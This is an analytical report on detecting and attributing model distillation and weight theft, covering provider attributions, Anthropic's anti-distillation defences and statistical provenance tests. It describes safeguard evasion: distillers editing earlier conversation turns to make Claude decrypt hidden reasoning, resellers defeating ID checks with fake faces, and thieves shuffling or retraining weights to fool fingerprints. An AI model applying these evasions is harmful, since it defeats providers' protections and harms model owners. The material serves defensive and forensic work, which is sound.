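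Prompt matching works less well against ordinary resale, because the prompts come from real customers with nothing in common. One proxy network in Anthropic's February report ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' traffic. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot secretly forwarded some Kimi users' requests to Claude, so people who thought they were using Kimi sometimes got Claude's answers. Those requests were as varied as those of any company's customers, so an investigator would probably learn more from the payment and network details than from the prompts.

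### From an account to a company

Investigators need further evidence to identify the company behind a group of linked accounts. Anthropic said in February that it based its attributions on network addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It attributed another campaign to MiniMax partly through timing. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, nearly half the traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

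A match to a named employee is much better evidence than timing, since any reseller's customers might switch quickly to a new model. Anthropic published its conclusions but not the underlying records, so outsiders can't check either kind of evidence. Shared proxies also make attribution harder. In its September report, Anthropic describes two pools of fraudulent accounts that Alibaba used, and says some of them also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An investigator who attributed everything an account sent to one company could therefore be wrong about much of it.

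The September figures are far larger than February's. Anthropic counted over 150,000 DeepSeek exchanges in the February report, and over 12.1 million during just 14 days of July in the September report. It attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, an average of about 1.6 million a day, which is consistent with a peak of nearly 3 million. Better detection may explain some of the increase, but the published numbers don't show how much.

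OpenAI's attribution is less well supported. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes attempts to extract hidden reasoning from the company's models and links a core group of the operators to Moonshot. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link. OpenAI also did not say how many of the users were connected to Moonshot or how many of the attempts succeeded.

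Business Today raised the possibility that Moonshot had used OpenAI's models to train Kimi K3, which came out on 16 July. The OpenAI campaign started at low volume on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, so the peak can't have helped train a model that was already public. Anthropic's allegation fits the release date better, since Anthropic attributes over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot over May, June and July.

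Moonshot denied in July that it had created K3 by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware. When Anthropic repeated its accusations against Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, in October, Zhipu did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose report The Straits Times published as *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Neither a general denial nor a day's silence is much evidence of who used which accounts. The accused firms could make a stronger case by publishing the sources of their training data.

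### Testing the government's list

The joint advisory's list of source models contains a plain error, so the advisory does not settle the matter, even though the agencies can draw on intelligence that companies lack. According to NSA, CISA and FBI, DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. Both came out after the period the agencies give and too late to have helped train the original V3 or R1.

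Most of the other models on the list were also released after R1. Claude 3.7 appeared in February 2025, the Gemini 2.5 previews in the spring, and Grok 4 in July. Of the 12, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps "GPT-4 Mini" were available before R1. OpenAI has never released a model called "GPT-4 Mini", so the agencies may have meant GPT-4o mini.

More charitably, the agencies may have meant later versions. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and kept updating the V3 line until December, so GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have contributed to the last V3 updates, but not to any version of R1. Most likely, somebody merged several periods of activity into one list, which would make the list unreliable as evidence about a particular model without refuting the broader accusation.

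Other entries raise smaller doubts. The advisory lists Gemini 3 Pro as a source for MiniMax's M2, but M2 came out in October 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November, so only a later M2 version could have used it. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model, which people can use without an account.

The claim that Moonshot extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" for K3 is possible, because Anthropic published its safety report on Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, about five weeks before K3 came out. But Anthropic's September report mentions only one distillation case involving a model of that class, which was Zhipu's attempt on Fable. The agencies may know something Anthropic left out, or one of the accounts may be wrong.

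Evidence about accounts shows what a company took but not how much it gained, so it can't establish the agencies' claim that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated that the February campaigns by Moonshot and MiniMax yielded 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with the 20 billion in the fine-tuning set of the open model Olmo 3. That yield is enough to improve a model meaningfully, but researchers have often found that training a model on a stronger model's answers makes it worse. On the same assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, which makes a large benefit more plausible but doesn't measure it.

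### What Anthropic's new defences achieved

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported "early evidence" that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. The company's more specific claim, quoted in The Straits Times, is that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. These tokens are the working that Claude writes out before its answer, and they are especially valuable as training data. The claim doesn't cover ordinary answers, so distillers who settle for those might be harvesting as much as before.

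Anthropic measured the fall itself, and it can count only the extraction it detects. If some distillers found a method that its classifiers miss, the measured total would fall without a real decline. According to CNN Chile, Anthropic said that it had not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to bypass the new defences, and that attackers spread their traffic across its own service, other companies' clouds and other providers. A fall on one platform could partly mean that they moved to another. The reduction is probably real, since Anthropic also blocked specific techniques, but an independent measurement would be much stronger evidence than the company's own figure.

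Anthropic's server returns Claude's reasoning in encrypted form, and the customer's software sends it back with the next request so that Claude can continue from it. Distillers discovered that they could get Claude to decrypt and print this reasoning by editing the earlier part of the conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the server now returns an error if the earlier text has changed. On several models the rule applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026, because abuse is most concentrated in new accounts. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 it applies to all accounts.

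On some models, only the account that produced a piece of reasoning, or an account linked to it, can now use that reasoning. If an unlinked account submits it, somebody has passed on a transcript, and the two accounts may belong to the same reseller. But the same thing happens when a Claude Code user switches accounts mid-session, so the provider would need to see it repeatedly before treating it as evidence of reselling.

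### What it costs legitimate users

Some developers have had to rewrite their software because the new rule can break programs that shorten long conversations, insert reminders or change the available tools partway through. Developers can avoid the error by letting the server drop the old reasoning, but Anthropic warns that this can significantly increase the number of tokens the model produces, and therefore the bill.

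The classifiers can also block legitimate requests. Anthropic puts their false-positive rate below 0.1%. At exactly 0.1%, a developer who sends 50,000 legitimate requests a month would have about 50 blocked. Because extraction attempts are rare, legitimate requests could make up a large share of everything blocked. If 1,000 of every million requests were extraction attempts and the classifiers caught them all, at that rate they would also block about 999 legitimate requests, or about half the total blocked. CNN Chile reports that since 24 September Anthropic has charged for blocked requests in areas where it puts the false-positive rate below 0.1%, so a developer may pay for an answer they never receive.

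Anthropic has also borne some of the cost. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that the company turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, sometimes within two hours. Fast bans help against resellers who use up accounts quickly, but they leave little time to ask an unusual customer for an explanation.

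The advisory recommends a riskier measure, subtly altering answers when a provider suspects distillation so that they make worse training data. A blocked customer knows to complain, but someone who gets a slightly worse answer about a contract or a medical dose might never find out. A provider should therefore need much stronger evidence to alter answers than to ask for identification.

### Checking who is behind an account

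In April 2026 Anthropic began asking selected users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. Signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country can trigger the request, and Anthropic bans accounts that fail the check. This is a sensible second step after an automated signal, because a traveller or a busy developer can resolve the suspicion in a few minutes.

Qian describes resellers getting around identity checks with AI-generated documents and faces, or through agents who recruit people in poorer countries to complete the checks. In an earlier black market for accounts on Worldcoin, an identity project based on iris scans, a scan from Cambodia or Kenya sold for under $30. At $30 each, verifying 3,500 accounts would cost $105,000, which would deter a student reselling a spare subscription but not a large technology company. The people whose faces agents sell can also be held responsible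 for fraud committed in their names.

An identity check can't establish whether credentials have been shared in a case like Mythos Preview, either, because the contractor was a real person with a real job and would presumably have passed. Repeating the check at random would catch some borrowers, but not those whose lender is willing to appear on camera each time.

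## Comparing two models when both sets of weights can be examined

An investigator who has the weights of both the original model and the suspect model can test whether they share an origin. If the suspect model's developer has published the weights, anyone can do this. Otherwise the investigator needs the developer's cooperation or a court order, or has to settle for tests that use only the model's answers. A developer who agrees to an inspection could hand over the wrong file, so the investigator should run it on some prompts and check that the answers match those of the public service.

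### Why separately trained models have unrelated weights

A language model consists of layers, each containing thousands of hidden units. A unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights and combines the results into a single number, which it passes on. Before training, the developer sets all the weights to random numbers. Training then adjusts them gradually, so a unit's final weights depend partly on their starting values.

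The order of the units is arbitrary too. Swapping unit 12 with unit 4,015, along with all their connections, leaves the model's answers the same apart from tiny rounding differences. Unit 12 in one model is therefore no more likely to resemble unit 12 in a separately trained model than to resemble any other unit in the same layer of that model.

Further training of a finished model, by contrast, starts from the existing weights and usually changes them only slightly, so unit 12 of the derived model still resembles unit 12 of the original.

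### A test with an exact error rate

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test based on these facts. Its null hypothesis, the assumption being tested, is that the two models' weights are independent because training started from separate random numbers. A model distilled from another's answers counts as independent if it had its own random start, so a match is evidence of shared weights and not just of distillation. The lack of a match doesn't rule out distillation.

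To test model A against model B, the investigator takes four steps:

1. Measure how similar A is to B. One simple measure is −(d₁ + d₂ + … + d_L), where L is the number of layers and each d is the distance between the two models' weights in one layer (the square root of the sum of the squared differences).
2. Make T copies of A, and put the hidden units of each copy in a new random order, along with their connections. Every copy still gives the same answers as A.
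3. Measure how similar each copy is to B.
4. Count the copies that are at least as similar to B as A is. If there are k of them, the p-value is (1 + k) / (1 + T).

Suppose the investigator makes 999 copies and none is as similar to B as A is. The p-value is then (1 + 0) / (1 + 999), or 0.001. If the models were independent, the original order of A's units would be no more special than any of the 999 random orders, and it would come top only one time in 1,000. If 49 copies had matched or beaten it, the p-value would be 0.05, which is weak evidence. (The pseudocode printed in the paper would return 0 in the first case, but its theorem and its experiments agree with the formula here.)

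The copies give the investigator a baseline for the raw distance. With that baseline, the distance measure separated the related pairs from the unrelated ones. Earlier researchers had concluded that the same measure was unreliable because they found that some related models are further apart than some unrelated ones.

The p-value is exact if A's random starting weights make every order of units equally likely and A's training method treats all units alike. Common training methods meet the second condition, but one that set each unit's learning rate according to its position would not. The test requires no assumptions about B, so an owner who knows how it trained A can trust a low p-value without trusting B's developer.

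The investigator can also choose the false-positive rate. If they declare a match only when the p-value is 0.001 or lower, they will wrongly flag an average of one in 1,000 pairs of independent models. Comparing one suspect with many public models requires a stricter threshold, because each comparison adds another chance of a false match.

### Results on real models

Getting a p-value of one in a million this way would take 999,999 copies. Zhu and colleagues also offer a test that needs no copies. It pairs each unit in A with a similar unit in B, then measures how well the pairing preserves the original order. If the models are independent, the pairing is random, and statisticians know how often a random pairing would preserve the order that well. The investigator can then combine the results from all the layers.

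Zhu and colleagues tried the method on 21 public models with the same 7-billion-parameter design. These formed 210 pairs, 69 of them related, and the tests identified all 69 as related. For these pairs, the shortcut gave p-values below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, about the smallest number the software could handle.

One of the related models was Llemma, a mathematics model descended from Llama 2. Its p-value was still below that limit, even though it had been trained on 750 billion more tokens, 37.5% of the number used to train Llama 2. A thief who hoped to hide a copy through ordinary further training would therefore have to spend a great deal, and the attempt might still not work.

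The researchers also examined Miqu-70B, the Mistral model that a customer's employee had leaked. Comparing it with Llama 2-70B again gave a p-value below the limit, while two other models of the same design gave 0.571 and 0.539. The result agrees with the Mistral chief executive's statement after the leak that the company had trained the model from Llama 2.

As a harder check for false positives, the researchers trained two models with the same design on the same data, but with different random starting weights and a different data order. They compared the models at four stages of training, up to 18 billion tokens. The p-values varied as expected by chance, so similar training alone didn't produce a match.

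### When somebody has tried to hide the copy

The exact test will probably find nothing if a thief has shuffled the units of the stolen model, which takes seconds and doesn't affect the model's answers. The test also requires both models to have the same design.

Zhu and colleagues' robust version handles the shuffling by matching the units twice. In many language models, each hidden unit in certain layers has two sets of incoming weights, called the gate and the up-projection, and multiplies their results. A thief who moves one set must move the other to the same place, or the model will stop working properly. The test therefore pairs the units of A and B once by their gate values and once by up-projection values, then checks whether the two pairings agree.

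This version has no exact guarantee, because nobody has proved that a thief couldn't find some other change that preserves the model's answers and fools the test. But its scores on the 141 unrelated pairs looked like ordinary p-values, and it detected every related pair. The researchers also tried a tougher attack, in which they replaced one layer's units with twice as many new ones, starting from random weights, and trained them to imitate the old layer. They did this to each of the model's 32 layers separately, but not to all of them at once, and the test detected the relationship every time.

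The robust version can compare models of different sizes and show which parts they share. Meta said it made Llama 3.2-3B by cutting down the larger Llama 3.1-8B, and the test identified which layers of the larger model had probably gone into the smaller one. This would help an investigator if a suspect had kept only part of a stolen model.

### Later fingerprints

Researchers have since proposed many other ways to compare models. Some use only the weights, and others compare the two models' activations, the numbers that pass between layers, on the same prompts.

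Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, start with the embedding table, which stores a list of n numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Their method, MDIR, finds the rotation that best turns one model's table into the other's. For related models, that rotation should be close to a simple reordering of the n columns. The method finds the closest reordering and gives the match a score, c, which can be at most n. Its estimate of the p-value is

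n! × exp(−c²/2).

The n! (n × (n − 1) × … × 1) is a penalty for searching every possible reordering. In a small Qwen model with n = 896, the score must exceed about 102 before the estimate falls below 1. Zhang and Goldstein discarded that model's embedding table and trained a new one with a different vocabulary. After 1.64 billion tokens the score was 94.5, which is no evidence, but after 3.28 billion it was 179.6, which gives a p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰. A thief who replaced the table and trained only briefly could therefore evade this check, so an investigator should also compare other parts of the model.

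The chance that the firm is innocent is far higher than a p-value of 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰ might suggest, because the investigator could have loaded the wrong file, or the firm may have had permission to use the weights.

Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, compare activations instead. Their method, TrFP, sends both models 200 secret prompts and records how much each layer changes the activations passing through it, relative to their size. If the vector entering a layer has length 10 and the layer changes it by a vector of length 2, the relative change is 0.2. TrFP also records how this figure differs from the previous layer's and how far the activations have moved from their starting point. Reordering the units doesn't affect any of these measurements. The resulting fingerprint is under 0.3 megabytes, so an owner could store one before a dispute.

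| Method | What the investigator needs | What it survived in tests | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact test (Zhu and colleagues) | Both sets of weights, same design | Heavy further training | Set by the investigator |
| Robust test (Zhu and colleagues) | Both sets of weights, and hardware to run the models | Pruning, changed design, one retrained layer | No guarantee; scores on 141 unrelated pairs looked like chance |
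| MDIR (Zhang and Goldstein) | Both sets of weights and some shared vocabulary; no need to run the models | Added noise, pruning, a new vocabulary after enough training | With the limit set at 1%, it found every related pair |
| TrFP (Tang and colleagues) | Both models running, with their activations visible | Further training, pruning, compression, merging | None in 672 unrelated pairs |

The last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 672 pairs came from only seven model families, which can form 21 different pairings. If we treat each pairing as one independent trial, zero errors in 21 trials is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 13%. TrFP's actual rate may well be much lower, but the method needs testing on more families before anyone relies on it in an accusation.

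*AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents another method, which uses the weight matrices and requires no training. It is designed to handle six kinds of later change, including reinforcement learning and upcycling, in which a developer builds a larger model from a smaller one and trains it further.

### Why similar activations can mislead

Older activation fingerprints can produce many false matches. In the same experiment, Tang and colleagues tested REEF, which scores the similarity of two models from 0 to 1, with a threshold of 0.5. It wrongly flagged all 672 unrelated pairs as related. Two newer methods, CREF and AttnDiff, flagged 97.9% and 71.4% of the same pairs.

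Part of the problem is that the similarity formula gives scores that are too high when each prompt produces thousands of numbers but there are only a few hundred prompts. Tang and colleagues applied it to two sets of random noise, each with 200 samples of 8,192 numbers, and it gave a similarity of 0.976. A corrected formula gave 0.001.

The correction didn't solve the problem for real models, though. Seven unrelated models still scored between 0.61 and 0.80 against one another, averaging 0.69. When the researchers replaced all the trained weights with random ones, the average fell to 0.46. Training seems to make models more alike internally, perhaps because they learn from similar text.

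REEF is somewhat more useful than its 100% false-positive rate suggests, because much depends on the threshold the investigator chooses. Zhang and Goldstein report that at a stricter threshold, which wrongly flags only 1% of unrelated pairs, REEF detected 63.4% of related pairs, while HuRef, an older method that works from the weights, detected 94.3%. A fingerprint's detection rate therefore means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

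### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

On 30 June 2025, the Chinese technology company Huawei published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion parameters. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) claimed that Huawei had upcycled Pangu from Qwen-2.5 14B, a smaller model from its rival Alibaba, instead of training it from scratch.

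In each layer of a model, four large tables of weights control attention, the process of relating the words in a text to one another. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of each table, which measures how spread out its weights are. This gave four curves for each model, showing how the spread changed from the first layer to the last. They then measured how closely Pangu's curves followed Qwen's.

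The correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927, where 1 would mean identical shapes. Most other pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The researchers also showed that the curves barely changed in several models openly built on others, including one that Alibaba itself had upcycled.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim on 5 July. Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) quotes it as saying that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". The lab also said that it had made key innovations in the design and that Pangu was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's own Ascend chips. It acknowledged using some open-source code and, according to The Decoder, said the code was properly licensed. Neither the chips nor the code licences show whether Pangu was built from another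 company's model, since a developer can continue training somebody else's model on any suitable chip.

HonestAGI's credibility was also in doubt. Somebody deleted the analysis from GitHub, though an archived copy survived. zhangxinyue (2025), writing for the news site TMTPost, reported that the analysis's unnamed author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica, while the paper lists six authors. But both models' weights were public, so anyone could repeat the calculation without trusting HonestAGI.

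The technical objections matter more. A standard deviation reduces millions of weights to one number, and two tables can have the same spread without sharing any weights. The curves may therefore match because of similar design and training choices, not copying. The paper itself reports correlations of up to 0.9 within the Qwen family and attributes the range to normal variation among models that share training methods. If shared training methods can produce a correlation of 0.9, then 0.927 isn't strong evidence of copying.

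The paper also gives no exact error rate, unlike Zhu and colleagues' test. It compared 12 models, so Pangu had 11 possible matches. Even a test with a 1% false-positive rate would have about a 10% chance of flagging at least one of 11 unrelated models. Yoon and colleagues argue that their fingerprint can persist through very long training because it was still detectable after Pangu's 13 trillion tokens, but this assumes that Pangu came from Qwen, which is the point in dispute.

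The method still performed well on the benchmark that Zhang and Goldstein used, finding 99.2% of related pairs at a 1% false-positive rate. The Pangu result justified a more specific test of the two models' individual units, but it was not enough to establish plagiarism. Zhang and Goldstein later included Pangu in their comparison of 25 models and listed it as "of unclear origin". Huawei could have made a stronger case by releasing versions of the model from the first days of training, when any inherited weights would have been much easier to spot.

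Alibaba had published Qwen-2.5 14B under a licence that allows others to modify and reuse it, so even if HonestAGI was right, Huawei didn't need a secret transfer to get the weights. The offence would have been to hide where the model came from and fail to give credit.

### What a match shows

A reliable match shows that two models share an ancestor, but not who handed over the file, when, in which direction, or whether the owner allowed it. A model stolen by an outsider looks the same as one that the chief executive gave away. For example, Miqu's weights would have been just as similar to Llama 2's if Miqu had never left Mistral's customer, so the match provides no information about the leak.

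The direction of copying is hard to establish because model A may come from model B, B from A, or both from a third model. Zhu and colleagues say that their test can't distinguish these cases, and Zhang and Goldstein describe a similar limitation in theirs. An investigator should therefore compare both models with every plausible public ancestor before accusing anyone.

A shared ancestor can be just a set of random starting weights. Zhang and Goldstein trained four small models, using two random starting points and two sets of training data. Models matched when they shared a starting point, even if their training data differed, but not when they shared only the training data. Two developers who used the same code, model size and random seed could therefore produce matching models without either having seen the other's trained weights. This is probably rare among large models, and the investigator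 can check for it by asking both developers how they generated their starting weights.

A match is much stronger evidence of a transfer if the owner trained its model from scratch and never published it. Once a public ancestor and a shared seed are ruled out, trained weights must have passed between the two firms or reached both from someone else. The owner can support its claim to have had them first by producing dated versions from throughout training, starting with the random initial weights. Someone who received only the finished file wouldn't have these versions.

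## Testing a model that can only be queried

If an investigator suspects that a commercial service uses a copied model but can't get the model's weights, they can open an account, send it prompts, and compare its answers with the original's. They can do this without anyone's cooperation, but it gives weaker evidence than comparing weights, because two models can give similar answers even if neither is a copy of the other.

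### Counting matching words

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) tested a simple method. The investigator sends the suspect model and the source model the same unfinished sentences and counts how often both continue with the same token.

The prompts must allow several reasonable continuations. Nearly every model continues "To be or not to" with "be", so a match there is useless as evidence. One prompt in the study was "Scholars carefully examined the fragile", which many different words could follow.

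Unrelated models still agree fairly often. Among the smaller models in the study, separately trained pairs chose the same token on an average of 33% of prompts, and the most similar pairs did so on 64%. No fixed level of agreement can therefore prove copying. The investigator needs control models, which resemble the source in purpose and ability but are not ancestors of the suspect. The test then has four steps:

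1. Send the same random prompts to the suspect, the source and every control.
2. Work out how often the source agrees with the suspect, and how often each control does.
3. For each control, calculate a p-value for the gap, assuming that the source is really no closer to the suspect than the control is.
4. Flag the suspect only if the source beats every control, using a threshold corrected for the number of comparisons.

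### How large a gap is enough

Suppose the suspect agrees with the source on 62% of 1,000 prompts, and with one control on 55%. The average of the two rates is 58.5%. If we treat the two samples as independent, the size of the gap relative to ordinary random variation is

z = (0.62 − 0.55) / √(2 × 0.585 × 0.415 / 1,000) ≈ 3.2,

which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.0007. (The samples aren't really independent, because both come from the same prompts.)

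That p-value is far below the usual threshold of 0.05. But an investigator with 100 controls makes 100 comparisons, which require a stricter threshold. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. This lowers it to 0.0005, and the result fails. If the same rates held on 2,000 prompts, z would be about 4.5 and the p-value about 0.0000035, which passes.

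Nikolić and colleagues use a more lenient version called Holm–Bonferroni, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be no greater than 0.05/100, the next no greater than 0.05/99, and so on, up to 0.05 for the largest. Under this rule, the 1,000-prompt result would fail only if about two-thirds of the controls also agreed with the suspect around 55% of the time. If only one control agreed that often and the rest agreed much less, the suspect would be flagged.

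Testing several suspects also adds comparisons. An owner who checks each of 50 services against 100 controls makes 5,000 comparisons, which lowers the Bonferroni threshold to 0.00001. The 2,000-prompt result would still meet that threshold.

### Results on 600 models

The researchers tested the method on over 600 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models. The models had 30 million to 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts, 90 to 95% of the matches the method reported were correct (its precision), and it found 80 to 90% of the derived models (its recall). About 500 prompts gave similar results when the researchers selected ones on which the candidate sources and controls tended to disagree.

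Most of the suspect models in these experiments were derived from one of the candidates. Precision would be lower in a search where most were not.

Precision depended heavily on the choice of controls. With only four controls chosen at random, it fell to 55% for a set of general-purpose models and below 10% for a more varied set that included medical and coding models. Two medical models can look suspiciously alike if all the controls are general-purpose.

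Sending more prompts doesn't fix this. In the more varied set, going from 1,000 prompts to 2,000 raised recall from 68% to 77% but lowered precision from 94% to 92%. More prompts reduce the effect of chance, so the test starts to detect real similarities with innocent causes, such as shared training data.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares Pythia-1.4B, an open research model, with a sister model that its developer trained separately on a deduplicated version of the same data. The two agreed on 79.8% of prompts, while Pythia-1.4B and one of its own descendants agreed on 77.1%. The best of the ten controls reached 64.5%, so the test gave a p-value of about 0.00001 for the sister models, even though neither was derived from the other. The conditions were somewhat unfavorable to the test, because the prompts came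 from the Pythia training data and none of the controls closely matched Pythia. But an investigator who doesn't know what a secretive developer trained on may not be able to choose better controls.

The study also leaves much larger models untested. A trillion-parameter model is 250 times larger than the largest in the study. Unrelated models of that size may agree with one another more often, because they have learned from much of the same text and make fewer odd mistakes. Developers also train them much more after the initial stage, which could weaken a model's resemblance to its source. And there may be only a handful of comparable models to use as controls.

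Chat formatting is a more immediate problem. Chat software typically wraps each message in hidden markers, and may add standing instructions, before passing it to the model. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) repeated the agreement test on models with up to 14 billion parameters, querying each one as its developer recommends. The probability that a related pair would look more similar than an unrelated pair was 0.556, where chance would give 0.5. It rose to 0.988 when they removed the chat formatting from every model, but an investigator usually can't do that with somebody else's service.

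### Traces of training order

Kuditipudi and colleagues proposed a different test in October 2025 that avoids the problem of choosing controls. Language models tend to memorize text from late in training slightly better than text from early in training. The owner takes a random sample of passages from its training data, measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each, and checks whether the later passages get higher probabilities.

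Developers normally shuffle their training data, so an unrelated model should not systematically favour the passages that the owner's model trained on last, even if both models trained on exactly the same text. This gives the test an exact false-positive rate, which the agreement test lacks.

The correlation between training order and probability was usually only between 0.001 and 0.1, so the owner needs many passages. For example, a correlation of 0.01 across a million passages is about ten times the typical random variation, which gives a p-value of around 10⁻²³. Some passages are inherently more predictable than others, and the researchers reduced this noise by subtracting the scores of an unrelated reference model.

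The test covered more than 40 models that other developers had made by further training Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ in all but a handful of cases. Three of the clearest misses were small models whose general quality had dropped sharply. The test also revealed that a published Pythia model was mislabelled. It was supposedly trained on the dataset without duplicates, but it matched the order of the dataset with duplicates, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

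Many services return only text, not probabilities, but the owner can estimate a probability by checking whether the service continues a passage as the training data does. With a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, one try on each of 3 million passages gave a p-value of 0.00016. The researchers estimated that a test of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, using 56 million requests, would cost $179.20 at May 2025 prices. At one request per second, however, the test would take about 650 days, and if the owner sent requests faster, the provider might well mistake the test for a distillation campaign.

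The owner also needs a reliable record of the order of its training data. Outsiders can't check the result unless the owner discloses some of that record, so the researchers suggest releasing only part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

### Finding several ancestors

A suspect model may have more than one ancestor, because a developer can merge two models or further train one that somebody else had already adapted. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, February 2026) describes a method that returns a list of likely ancestors instead of a single model.

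The method measures how far the suspect's answers are from each candidate's on every prompt. It then randomly shuffles the candidates' scores within each prompt, 1,000 times, and counts how often chance alone produces a candidate as close as the closest one. If this happens in 5% of the shuffles or fewer, the method adds the closest candidate to the list and repeats the test on the rest. It stops when no remaining candidate passes the test.

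With enough prompts, the method guarantees at least a 95% probability that its list contains every true ancestor among the candidates. The guarantee does not limit how many non-ancestors the list includes, so a list of every candidate would also satisfy it.

In practice the lists were short. When two of the 50 candidates were true ancestors, the list contained both 96% of the time and averaged 2.1 models. The researchers used 455 models with up to 3 billion parameters and, in most experiments, 100,000 prompts.

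Qiu and colleagues also suggest using the first p-value as a "Non-Infringement Score" for a developer accused of copying. The score averaged over 0.85 for models with no ancestor among the candidates and close to zero for derived models. A high score is useful to the defence but doesn't prove independence, since the real source might not be among the candidates.

### Shared mistakes

Stemma, a method from Zhang and colleagues in July 2026, checks whether a suspect model repeats the source model's distinctive mistakes, much as teachers sometimes catch cheating by looking for identical wrong answers. It starts with 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a public test of general knowledge. It looks for questions where the source chooses the same wrong option in most orderings of the options and an unrelated model does not often make the same mistake. The method keeps the best 40 questions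 and asks the suspect each one in four orderings. The suspect's score is the share of those 160 answers that repeat the source's mistakes.

Only the chosen option counts, so wording and chat formatting matter much less than in the agreement test. In one example, the chat version of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B matched the source model's choice on 39 of the 40 selected questions, while Qwen3-1.7B, which has a separate origin, matched it on 10.

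The researchers then tested 770 pairs of models. Stemma found 87.8% of the related pairs when its threshold was set to wrongly flag 1% of unrelated ones. In a second experiment, which varied the instructions, reference documents and sampling settings given to some of the models, it found 93.5% at the same false-positive rate. All of these models came from just seven families, so the threshold might produce more false alarms on an unfamiliar one. The researchers say the score should not be the sole basis for an accusation.

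Independent tests of these methods are especially valuable. In *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) constructed prompts for which the source model only slightly preferred one token to another, then checked whether the suspect model had the same preference. They reported high detection rates and almost no false positives on around 700 derived models. When Zhang and colleagues tested the method on their own models, with the usual chat formatting, it scored 0.516, barely better than chance. Zhang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but the difference is still large enough to worry an investigator who had planned to rely on this one.

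| Method | What the investigator needs | Largest model tested | What limits the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement test (Nikolić and colleagues) | 500 to 3,000 prompts and good controls | 4 billion parameters | A correction for luck, but not for badly chosen controls |
| Training order (Kuditipudi and colleagues) | The owner's training order and often millions of queries | 12 billion | An exact false-positive rate |
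| Ancestor list (Qiu and colleagues) | Tens of thousands of prompts and a list of candidates | 3 billion | A limit on missed ancestors, given enough prompts |
| Stemma (Zhang and colleagues) | 160 queries and the source's token scores | 14 billion | A threshold chosen from the test results |

All of these results weaken when the holder adapts the model to avoid recognition.

### Marks implanted in advance

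Before releasing a model, its owner can train it to answer a secret prompt with a random string, then test suspect models with that prompt instead of relying on natural resemblance. If the string has 64 random bits, an unrelated model has about a 1 in 18 quintillion chance of producing it, so a match leaves little room to argue about controls or shared training data.

Other marks put a faint statistical pattern into everything the model writes. Qiu and colleagues point out that marks added through training can be expensive and may make the model worse. Hu and colleagues note that these marks come too late for a model that is already public. Further training can erase them, so a missing mark is only weak evidence that a suspect model was not derived from the marked one.

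The developer can also give each recipient a differently marked copy. Suppose it supplies its model to 20 cloud companies and government testers, and each copy has its own secret string. If a suspicious service later produces the seventh string, it is almost certainly running a descendant of the seventh copy. Even if the developer tries all 20 strings, the probability that an unrelated model matches any of them is only about 1 in 900 quadrillion.

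The string shows which copy leaked, but not whether the seventh recipient passed it on deliberately or lost it to an employee or a hacker. The investigator still learns whose logs and staff to look at first, which could save months.

A mark could also point to the wrong organisation. If the developer keeps a duplicate of a recipient's marked copy, an employee of the developer could leak it and the recipient could be blamed. The developer should therefore delete its duplicate of each marked copy after delivery, or at least record who opens it. It should also give an outside party a sealed list of the strings beforehand, so that nobody can accuse it of inventing a mark later.

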